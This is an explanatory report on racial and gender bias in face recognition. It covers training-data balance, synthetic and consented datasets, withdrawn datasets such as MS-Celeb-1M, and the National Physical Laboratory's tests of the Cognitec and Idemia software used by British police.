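Training sets, however, need different treatment from test sets. Wu and Bowyer note that a variety of head poses helps a network during training, so every group should have a similar range of poses, not only frontal portraits. Mislabelled photographs do more direct damage. If officials or web scrapers file two women under one name, training teaches the network to represent their faces as similar, and so to confuse them. A group with more such mistakes benefits less from the same number of photographs.

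### Results at a single threshold

Most of these experiments have another weakness in how they report accuracy. Real systems use one threshold for everybody, but according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026), most researchers still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which hides the gap in false positives. A single accuracy figure also combines false positives with missed matches, which cause different harms.

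Linghu and colleagues trained the same ArcFace network on Balancedface and on Globalface and used one threshold for all groups. They scored inequality from 0, when every group has the same error rate, to 1, when all the errors fall on one group:

| Test set | Training set | Inequality in false positives | Inequality in missed matches | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Faces in the Wild | Globalface | 0.64 | 0.06 | 78.5% |
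| Racial Faces in the Wild | Balancedface | 0.64 | 0.13 | 74.1% |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | Globalface | 0.82 | 0.13 | 74.9% |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | Balancedface | 0.44 | 0.20 | 76.6% |

Giving each group an equal share of the training data nearly halved the inequality in false positives on one test set and left it unchanged on the other. It increased the inequality in missed matches on both. Individual results could therefore be cited as evidence that balanced data works or that it doesn't.

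The test behind the unchanged score of 0.64 was so small that it could easily have missed a real improvement. The false positive scores that Linghu and colleagues report for Racial Faces in the Wild move in steps of about 0.06, which, with four groups of equal size, implies only about 11 false positives in total. If seven fell on one group, two on each of two others and none on the fourth, the score would be 0.64. Moving a single false positive to another group could change it to 0.58 or 0.70.

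### What the network and the training method contribute

Developers can also change how the network learns without changing the data. Wang and Deng gave each group its own margin. A larger margin makes the network push members of that group further apart during training. A second program adjusted the margins for African, Asian and Indian faces as training went on, and kept the Caucasian margin fixed.

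The most equal network, trained on Balancedface, had error rates between 5.6% and 6.1% for all four groups. It achieved this partly by giving Caucasian faces no margin, which left Caucasian errors at 5.7%, compared with 3.8% under ordinary ArcFace. Another version kept the usual ArcFace margin for Caucasian faces and raised it for the others. Compared with ordinary ArcFace, this reduced African errors from 6.0% to 5.0% and Asian errors from 6.3% to 5.2%, and no group did worse. The results were less equal, but all four groups had lower error rates than with the most equal network, and African errors fell far more than they had from the switch to balanced data.

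Linghu and colleagues' method trains a network to tell lookalikes apart, because those pairs are the most likely to become false positives. ArcFace compares each photograph with a central point for each person, and their method adds direct comparisons between photographs. For each photograph, its most reliable version picks the ten most similar faces of other people from the same racial group and trains the network to represent them as less similar. With a large network trained on Balancedface, inequality in false positives on Balanced Faces in the Wild fell from 0.64 to 0.34, and the network found slightly more matches. With a smaller network, inequality fell only from 0.44 to 0.42.

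The design of the network (its architecture) also matters. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) used an automated search to look for designs that were both accurate and fair. On two widely used datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2, they found networks that were more accurate and fairer than other high-performing designs and existing methods of reducing bias, often by large margins. They conclude that biases are inherent in architectures. Their results show that a developer can reduce bias without adding faces to the training data, but not that the faces are unimportant, because a network of any design can learn only from the data it is trained on.

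Making a network deeper has mixed effects. When Wu and Bowyer increased one network from 50 layers to 100, its missed matches for Asian women fell from 35% to 18%. But when Linghu and colleagues made the same change to their ArcFace network, inequality in false positives rose from 0.44 to 0.64 on Balanced Faces in the Wild. These results are compatible because a deeper network can find more matches for everyone while its remaining false positives are more concentrated in some groups.

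*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested 266 combinations of ten models, four training methods and seven datasets. The model, training method and dataset each affected both accuracy and the gap between men and women. Despite the title, the task was guessing gender, which is facial analysis rather than recognition, and the seven datasets were used for testing, not training. The study is most useful here as a warning about tests, because the same model appeared biased against women on some gender-balanced datasets and against men on others.

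### Synthetic faces in equal shares

Equal numbers of real photographs from each demographic group are hard to obtain, so some researchers generate faces by computer. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that lets them set the age, race and gender of each invented person. They trained a face recognition network on about 500,000 images of 10,000 such people and compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace.

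Their measure divides the missed-match rate of the worst-served racial group by the overall rate, so 1 means parity. At a threshold that allowed one false positive in 1,000, the averages over five tests were:

| Training set | Worst group's missed matches relative to overall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 76.4% |
| HyperFace | 1.28 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 93.5% |

Karpukhin and colleagues call the improvement over Vec2Face a 40% reduction, but a fall from 1.53 to 1.10 is 28%. The SynthFaces network's lower accuracy is a bigger problem. On one of the five tests, it was wrong about 8.7% of pairs, compared with about 0.7% for the Vec2Face network. Inaccurate networks also look fairer by this measure. A network can't miss more than 100% of any group's matches, so if it misses 80% overall, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, however badly it performs on one group.

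Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to an earlier stage of training and partly to balanced data, which can lower scores on tests made up mostly of white faces. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, because the SynthFaces and Vec2Face networks also differ in depth and in the number of training images. To show that balanced synthetic faces reduce bias, they would need to train the same network on two synthetic sets of equal size, one balanced and one skewed. The results also cover only missed matches, where NIST finds smaller gaps between demographic groups than it does for false matches.

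### How much of the gap better data closes

Wang and Deng's experiments allow a rough estimate, although accuracy is an imperfect measure:

| Change in the training set | Gap between best and worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian share cut from 70% to 40%, same size | 7.7 to 5.5 points | 86.4% to 86.6% |
| Globalface to Balancedface, no margin | 5.6 to 3.0 points | 92.1% to 92.4% |
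| Globalface to Balancedface, ArcFace | 3.5 to 2.5 points | 95.4% to 94.6% |

A more even mix thus closed about 30% to 50% of the gap. Average accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points, and in two of the three comparisons it did not fall. Most of the loss was for Caucasian people. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can avoid this loss by adding faces instead of replacing them.

A larger training set can reduce errors even without any attempt to balance it. Wu and Bowyer compared two networks of the same design, one trained on a larger set called Glint360K. With the larger set, the rate of missed matches fell from 18.4% to 10.0% for Asian women, from 8.4% to 2.0% for Black women and from 2.9% to 1.2% for white men. However, the rate for Asian women rose from about 6 times the rate for white men to about 8 times.

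Commercial developers train on larger datasets than these experiments used. Globalface has only 38,000 people, and Linghu and colleagues used the BUPT sets partly because much larger collections lack reliable labels for race. Hong and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to such collections. In VMER and Balanced Faces in the Wild, the advantage of adding people from the right group shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that a company with millions of faces would gain less from each extra face. But size alone has not solved the problem, since the best commercial programs in NIST's tests still have large gaps in false positives.

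After the *Gender Shades* audit, companies credited new, more diverse data for their improvements, but those programs classified gender rather than identifying people, and the companies may have changed other things too. The academic experiments are a fairly good guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size in a product that police might buy. Measuring that would require training a commercial network on two different mixes of faces and submitting both versions to NIST, an experiment that is still missing and that only the companies can run.

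## How diverse face datasets are collected: scraping, consent and synthetic faces

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can help a badly served group by adding its faces to the training set without removing anyone else's. Developers have mostly copied faces from the web. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, list seven prominent public training sets released between 2014 and 2018. The makers of all seven collected the photographs without informed consent. A developer who wants to avoid this can pay volunteers or generate faces by computer.

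### Why scarce groups are the most exposed

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) describe a conflict between privacy and representation that they faced while building their own test set. They wanted equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women, so they chose 20 celebrities from each group and 20 photographs of each celebrity. Their source, the IMDB-WIKI collection, had 338,896 photographs of people labelled white and only 29,613 of people labelled Black.

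A balanced dataset uses a larger share of a group's photographs when the source has fewer of them. If a developer takes n photographs from a group that has N in the source, the average chance that a photograph is included is n/N. Here n was 800 for each skin type, so the chance was about 0.24% for a photograph of a white celebrity and 2.7% for one of a Black celebrity, or 11 times as high. Raji and colleagues say it was twice as high, but the counts they publish imply the larger figure.

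Appearing in a small test set does a film star little harm, but Raji and colleagues give a more worrying example. A startup signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect the faces of millions of citizens, without seeking their active consent. The startup gained access to CCTV, a national face database and security systems at airports and at railway and bus stations. A company whose software performed badly on African faces could describe such a deal as following the usual advice to make datasets more representative.

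Raji and colleagues had no way to reach the celebrities to ask for permission. Letting people opt out would have achieved little, since most would never learn that they were in the dataset. Each removal would also have changed the test, making new results harder to compare with old ones.

However, the dilemma arises partly from scraping. Databases of film stars contain few Black women, but a developer who recruits participants in Lagos can find as many as the budget allows.

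### Does being in a training set make someone easier to identify?

Xiang's case for better data assumed that surveillance depends on who is in the gallery, not on who is in the training set. Dulhanty and Wong tested something close to this assumption using an existing ArcFace network, trained on 5.2 million photographs of 93,431 celebrities from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. They picked 1,000 people who were in that training set and 1,000 who were not, with equal numbers of men and women and 50 photographs of each person. In each test, they placed one photograph of a person among more than a million pictures of other people and searched for it using another photograph of the same person.

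| | Right person ranked first, in training set | Right person ranked first, not in training set | Reduction in failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.71% | 75.73% | 16% |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% | 5% |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% | 26% |

The network found women less often than men among people outside the training set, but slightly more often among people inside it. A campaigner for representation could cite this as a benefit to women, and a privacy campaigner could cite it as a harm. Xiang's premise holds in a weaker form. Nobody can find a person whose picture is not in the gallery, but training on people's pictures does seem to make them somewhat easier to find if they are in it.

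The experiment covers only one network, and Dulhanty and Wong did not assign people to the training set at random. The people in it may have been more famous than those left out, with clearer photographs. Because both collections came from the web, some of the test photographs may also have been among the training photographs, which would exaggerate the effect. But they matched people by name, so anyone listed under two spellings could have ended up in the wrong group, which would hide part of the effect.

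### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of 100,000 people, and took it down in 2019 after critics objected to how it had collected them. Although the images were gathered without consent, the dataset was fairly diverse. Raji and colleagues looked up the ethnicity of 41,678 people on its list of names and found that 37% were white, 21% Black and 19% Asian.

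*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) tracked the use of such datasets after their release by examining 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild (a standard test set), DukeMTMC (a set for tracking people across several cameras), or datasets and models derived from them. Duke's researchers had also withdrawn their dataset in 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, the study still found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

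Most of this use was through derivatives, and Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets. Some developers had cropped or cleaned the photographs, and others had added labels, including race or ethnicity in three cases. Copies of the original MS-Celeb-1M also remained on file-sharing sites. Microsoft explained the withdrawal only by saying that its "research challenge is over", which gave other researchers no clear reason to stop using the dataset.

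Trained networks are even harder to recall. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the repositories offered the networks under licences that permitted commercial use. A company could therefore benefit from the photographs without downloading any. It is unclear whether this was legal, because Microsoft's licence did not specify whether its limits covered trained networks, and it went offline with the dataset's website.

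Fairness and privacy researchers depend on the same data. Wang and Deng drew most of Balancedface from MS-Celeb-1M, and Dulhanty and Wong, who wanted realistic results, used the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M after the dataset was withdrawn. Alternatives are becoming scarcer. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 training sets that were once public, ten of which were no longer available from their makers.

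Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state whether a licence covers networks trained on the data, and that conferences ask authors whether a dataset they used has been withdrawn. These rules are sensible for academic researchers but would do little about a company that keeps its training data secret. Peng and colleagues say their proposals do not cover malicious users.

### What consent and payment cost

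Sony AI tried to do better with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, Nature, 2025). The dataset has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with 44.7% of the photographs from Africa. Everyone pictured signed a consent form that covered the use of their biometric data. They also reported their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time the task took.

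Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each. Xiang and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of them, including 5,855 with faulty consent or copyright forms, so each photograph they kept cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, not counting the wages of the 25 staff who worked on the project. At $30 each, the two million photographs in Globalface would cost $60 million. A training set could cost less per photograph, because Sony's price partly reflects detailed whole-body labels that face recognition does not need. But Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale training requires.

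Payment also gave people a reason to send in strangers' photographs, because the companies that recruited volunteers offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. The same rate would imply about 57 more among the other 1,617. Photographs found online may still be the contributors' own, so this does not prove fraud, but the dataset may contain a few people who never agreed to be in it.

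FHIBE's consent rules excluded people who could not pass a short English test and people living in mainland China, California, Texas, Washington or Illinois (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). IBM had faced claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law over its Diversity in Faces dataset. Older people and people with lighter skin remained under-represented in FHIBE.

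Contributors can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then replaces their photographs where it can and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Withdrawal does not affect technology that others have already derived from the data. This limit matters less than it would for a training set, because Sony lets developers use the photographs only for testing, except when they are training tools that detect or reduce bias. A network that was only tested on a photograph contains nothing of the person in it.

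Testing can also reduce the need to collect new faces. Three face verification networks found fewer true matches for people who use she/her pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to this group's more varied hairstyles. They suggest that developers could make a network less sensitive to changes in hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

Sony forbids using the benchmark to evaluate law enforcement tools. This respects contributors who would not want to help the police, but it also prevents police forces from using the benchmark to check their own software for bias. Training has changed little, since two of the three networks in Sony's test were trained on a refined version of MS-Celeb-1M.

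### How developers make synthetic faces

Synthetic faces promise the quantity that Sony could not afford. To be useful for training, a generator must invent a person and then show that person many times, in different poses and lighting, because a recognition network learns from matching pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe three methods:

- In a generative adversarial network, one network produces faces while another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other.
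- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that developers have added to real photographs. It can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new face.
- A 3D model starts from scans of real heads, to which software adds hair, clothing and lighting.

The 3D method is the least common, partly because of its cost. One study put this at $7,200 for 100,000 images, or about 7 cents each, which is less than a hundredth of what Sony paid per photograph.

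Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* reports that generators need only thousands of real images, compared with the millions that go into training a recognition network directly. This understates how much real data many of them use. To keep an invented person's face consistent, developers often guide the generator with embeddings from an existing face recognition network, which somebody trained on real people. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, traced both sources for nine synthetic datasets, including these four:

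| Synthetic dataset | Synthetic images | Real images used to train the generator | Real data behind the identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace | 1 million | 70,000 | the same 70,000 images |
| IDiff-Face | 503,000 | 70,000 | 5.8 million images |
| CemiFace | 550,000 | 494,000 | 4.2 million images |
| Digi2Real | 400,000 | 42.2 million | 511 head scans |

IDiff-Face relies on another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, which contains 5.8 million images. A developer who trains on IDiff-Face depends on those photographs without ever handling them.

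Accuracy is less of an obstacle to using synthetic faces than it was. In Borsukiewicz and colleagues' 2025 review, networks trained on the best synthetic dataset, VariFace, scored 95.67% on standard tests, compared with 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace, a real dataset of about 500,000 images. But VariFace's makers have not released it, and CASIA-WebFace is tiny by commercial standards. Developers still need real faces for testing. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) notes that even researchers who propose new synthetic training sets evaluate them on photographs of real people.

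### When an invented face belongs to someone

A generator can also reproduce a face from its training data. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six synthetic datasets with the photographs used to train their generators and found leaked information about real people in all six.

It is difficult to measure how often synthetic faces leak real ones from the training data. The usual method finds the real photograph closest to each synthetic face and counts a leak if their similarity is above a match threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues (2026) set the threshold to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons. By this method, every image in five synthetic datasets counted as a leak from CASIA-WebFace, though none of the five was made using it. With 494,000 real photographs in the comparison, each synthetic face would match about 494 of them by chance.

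Their own measure is the chance that a synthetic face resembles its closest real match more than a real person resembles their closest lookalike. A score of 50% means the synthetic faces resemble real people no more than real people resemble one another. Three of the nine datasets showed leakage by this measure, and CemiFace was the worst. Most synthetic images drew on several people rather than one. Leakage is therefore a real fault but probably avoidable. Avoiding it would protect people from being recognised in the output, but their photographs would still have been copied.

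### False diversity and bypassed consent

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn of two other risks. One is "diversity-washing", in which synthetic faces make a dataset look representative without adding much real variety. Microsoft built the 100,000 invented people in its FaceSynthetics dataset from 511 head scans, or about 196 people per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Software can give one scan many hairstyles and skin textures, but this may teach a network little about how Black women's faces differ from one another. An auditor who counted the invented people in each group would not see how few scans they came from.

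Face generators can also be skewed. When one of the two researchers asked a commercial generator to randomise race, it returned mostly white people, and it had no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. The test covered one product at one time, and later generators may do better, but it shows why a developer should ask how many real people from each group a generator learned from.

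The other risk is that synthetic data lets companies get round consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements that make companies delete deceptively collected data and the models trained on it. To order the same for a model trained on synthetic faces, the regulator would have to trace it back through those faces and their generator to the original photographs, and few companies keep such thorough records. If a company builds its faces from scans of willing people, there may be no deception to punish.

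Whitney and Norman treat that last case as a loss, because consent rules have given regulators a way to stop harmful software. But if everyone scanned had agreed, a regulator would have no good reason to object to the data. The harm would come from how people used the software, which a law on use would address more directly. Their objection is much stronger where the generator was trained on scraped photographs, because the company benefits from those photographs while appearing not to have used them.

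### The person in the data and the person on camera

Whitney and Norman distinguish between a data subject, whose face is in the dataset, and a model subject, about whom the software makes a decision. Paying volunteers protects data subjects. Synthetic faces protect them only if the real faces used to train the generator came from people who agreed. A man walking past a police camera is a model subject, and he has not agreed to anything, regardless of how the developer collected the training faces.

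He may still benefit from either method if it makes a false match less likely. Paid photographs of real people are the safer choice, but they are expensive, and balanced synthetic faces have so far tended to narrow error gaps while somewhat reducing accuracy. Neither method changes how often the police search for people like him, what they do with a correct match, or whose pictures they keep in the gallery.

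Researchers quoted by Science News plan to train a network on synthetic faces and then refine it on real photographs from people who have consented. Developers could also train the face generator on photographs collected with consent. At Sony's price of about $30 per usable photograph, replacing the 70,000 images used to train SynFace's generator would cost about $2.1 million, which a large company could easily afford. Developers could not use Sony's photographs for this, because the contributors agreed to testing and not to training.

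## A test of British police software: algorithm bias, threshold and who is searched

Contributors to Sony's benchmark agreed to tests of software, but not of police software. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police photographed 401 people who agreed to tests of police software. They came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used the photographs to test Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

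Every British police force uses this program for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run around 25,000 searches a month, and the probe image is typically a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The laboratory measured errors for each group at several thresholds, then calculated how the results would change with a different mix of people in the probe images. Its figures help show how much of the burden on Black people comes from the software and how much from whom the police search for.

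### 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody images

The volunteers included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. Their 3,914 photographs were custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The testers put one portrait of each volunteer in the gallery and used the other 3,513 photographs as probes, which the software should have matched to those portraits. They then searched with all 3,914 photographs, each time leaving the pictured volunteer's portrait out of the gallery so that there was no correct match to find.

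The rest of the gallery was about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 images each of Asian, Black and white women and of Asian, Black and white men. These equal shares largely remove the watchlist imbalance effect, so differences in false positives come mainly from the software. The laboratory mentions informed consent from the volunteers but not from the people in the custody images.

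The photographs were better than many police probes. All were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV.

### What the threshold changes

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for somebody in the gallery. But without a threshold it also returns a face when the person is absent. The laboratory therefore measured how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned a wrong one for somebody absent, at five thresholds:

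| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very uncertain, because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error and probably comes from a single false positive. However, the difference between the two rates is much too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is only about four, but the absolute gap is 39 percentage points, up from 5 at 0.8.

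The average for Black people also combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. Asian men (5.3%) and Asian women (3.0%) both had higher rates than Black men.

At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappear but the rate of missed matches becomes unequal: 2% for Asian people, 9% for white people and 13% for Black people (17% for Black men). No threshold in the table therefore makes this software both equal across groups and highly effective.

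### Whose face comes back

A false positive in a retrospective search harms somebody in the gallery, so the laboratory also counted the top-ranked wrong faces by group. Most belonged to the same group as the person in the probe.

It did this for three mixes of probes. One had equal numbers from each of the six groups. Another followed the census of England and Wales, in which 81.7% of people are white, 9.3% Asian and 4.0% Black. The third followed arrest figures from the early 2020s, in which Black people make up about 10% of arrests among these groups, and nine in ten of the Black people arrested are men. The table gives each group's share of the top-ranked wrong faces:

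| Mix of probes | Threshold | Black women | Black men | Black people in total | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none | 20% | 15% | 35% | 13% |
| Equal shares | 0.7 | 37% | 12% | 49% | 4% |
| Census | none | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Census | 0.7 | 15% | 5% | 20% | 16% |
| Arrests | none | 4% | 10% | 14% | 47% |
| Arrests | 0.7 | 9% | 16% | 25% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias". This is true if the comparison starts from equal shares, but no police force searches for equal numbers of people from each group. At a threshold of 0.7, moving from equal shares to the census mix cuts the Black share from 49% to 20%, a bigger change than the threshold makes in any mix.

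For the more realistic pair, the census and arrest mixes, the conclusion does not hold for Black people as a whole. Moving from the census mix to the arrest mix raises their share by 4 points with no threshold and by 5 points at 0.7. Applying the threshold, which keeps people on the list according to the software's unequal scores, raises it by 10 or 11 points, depending on the mix.

However, the total combines an increase for Black men with a decrease for Black women. At a threshold of 0.7, the arrest mix raises the share of Black men from 5% to 16% but lowers the share of Black women from 15% to 9%, because police arrest few women. For Black men, then, the mix matters more than the threshold, and the laboratory's conclusion holds.

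### Separating the software from the search

The threshold is only a rough stand-in for algorithmic bias. A cleaner test is to change either the error rates or the mix and keep the other fixed. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, in the proportions of the arrest figures, with the threshold at 0.7:

| Person in the probe | Searches | False positive rate | Searches with a false positive |
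|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 7 | 48.0% | 3 |
| Asian men | 72 | 38.6% | 28 |
| Black women | 10 | 71.6% | 7 |
| Black men | 86 | 26.8% | 23 |
| White women | 133 | 14.9% | 20 |
| White men | 692 | 8.4% | 58 |

Searches for Black people produced 30 of the 139 false positives, or 22%. The laboratory reports 25% because it also counts Black faces that the software returned in searches for other people.

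If the software had the same error rate for every group, the 22% would fall to 10%, which is the Black share of the searches. If police kept the present software but searched for people in census proportions, the figure would fall to 13%, so equal error rates would help slightly more. For Black men alone, searching in census proportions would help more, because their share would fall from 17% to 3%, compared with 9% under equal error rates.

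Better training data might bring about the first change, but the second could come only from the police, or from whatever leads them to search for some groups more than others. The arrest mix is also just a guess at whom police search for, because the people in CCTV stills may differ from those arrested.

Shares can also make a threshold look harmful when it helps. With no threshold, all 1,000 searches would return a wrong face at the top of the list, and by the laboratory's figures 140 of those faces would belong to Black people. At 0.7, only about 130 searches would return anyone, and about 33 of the top faces would belong to Black people. The Black share rises from 14% to 25%, but the number of Black people wrongly returned at the top falls by about three quarters. White men benefit even more, as their number falls from 470 to about 38.

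### The real gallery

The Police National Database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery and does not hold equal numbers of images from each group. If its 19 million images were split between groups in the same proportions as arrests, it would have about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test gallery, and about 190,000 images of Black women, roughly six times as many as the test gallery.

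At the same threshold, a gallery like that would produce more false positives for everybody, but the increase would be far greater for white men. The error gap between searches for white men and those for Black women would therefore probably be narrower than in the test.

That would not make the system fair to the people in the gallery. Black people make up about 10% of arrests but 4% of the population, so a Black person is more likely to have a custody image there.

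### The police dispute over the threshold

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

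At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall in searches with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. Investigators understandably objected, but the figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct, because a search that returns an innocent person also counts as a potential match.

The laboratory's results suggest that many of the lost leads may have been wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cut false positives from 32.6% to 0.2% of searches for people who were not in the database, while the share of true matches found fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%. But CCTV stills are often much worse than the test photographs, and a poor picture lowers the score for the right person as well, so some of the lost leads were surely right. Before reversing the decision, the council could have counted, in a sample of past cases, how many correct identifications the higher threshold would have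 lost.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds over 99% of true matches. In the test, the software found 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75, so police probably use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. A search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else one time in ten at 0.8 and nearly four times in ten at 0.75. The Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with those rates.

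The main defence of the software is that people check its results. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at each potential match and find other evidence before acting on it. The laboratory did not test this step, so its error rates measure the software's false matches, not wrongful arrests. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

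Few outsiders could have challenged the decision at the time. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the council's behalf. The Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold, though its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) includes plans for an independent oversight body.

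### The replacement algorithm

Part of the problem was old software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time of the laboratory's report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, the false positive rate of Cognitec's software for West African women over 65, the group with the highest rate, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Police could probably have reduced the bias by updating the software.

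The Home Office instead bought a program from Idemia, one of the companies that had narrowed its error gaps in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports results for the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3981 and the highest for a wrong face was 3051, so any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind for any group.

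To see whether the software had any bias, the testers had to set the threshold too low on purpose. The table compares the two programs at settings where their overall false positive rates were similar:

| | Overall | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, threshold 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

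With Idemia's software, the rate for Black people was 1.6 times the rate for white people. At a still lower threshold of 2010, Idemia's error rates would produce about 40 false positives in the 1,000 searches in the arrest mix, four of them in searches for Black people. That is 10%, the same as their share of the searches, compared with 22% for Cognitec. Better software can therefore remove nearly all of the algorithm's contribution to the disparity. The rest comes from who is searched, so the laboratory's conclusion about the mix of probes is closer to the truth for Idemia's software than for Cognitec's.

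The test does not show whether more representative training data made the difference, because the laboratory does not describe either company's training set.

The perfect test scores also do not guarantee perfect results in use. If the actual false positive rate at the chosen threshold were 0.02%, the testers would expect fewer than one error in 3,914 searches and could easily have seen none. Under the formula for larger galleries, that rate would rise to about 2% in a gallery as large as the Police National Database. Poor CCTV images would also lower the scores for true matches, which might tempt police to lower the threshold again.

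The laboratory's definition of a fair system is also rather lenient. It accepts a gap between groups that is not statistically significant, and a small test can miss a real gap. At the threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but with only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the laboratory could not rule out chance. Testing more volunteers would make it harder for software with a real gap to pass.

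The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test does not fix the operating threshold and says police can change it later. Police could therefore repeat the 2024 dispute with the new program, but they would have less reason to if the program finds as many true matches in CCTV stills as it did in the test.

In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about a national roll-out. The government had committed £26 million to the service. It is unclear whether any force was using the program by December 2026. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that forces were still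 using Cognitec's software when the inspectors visited.

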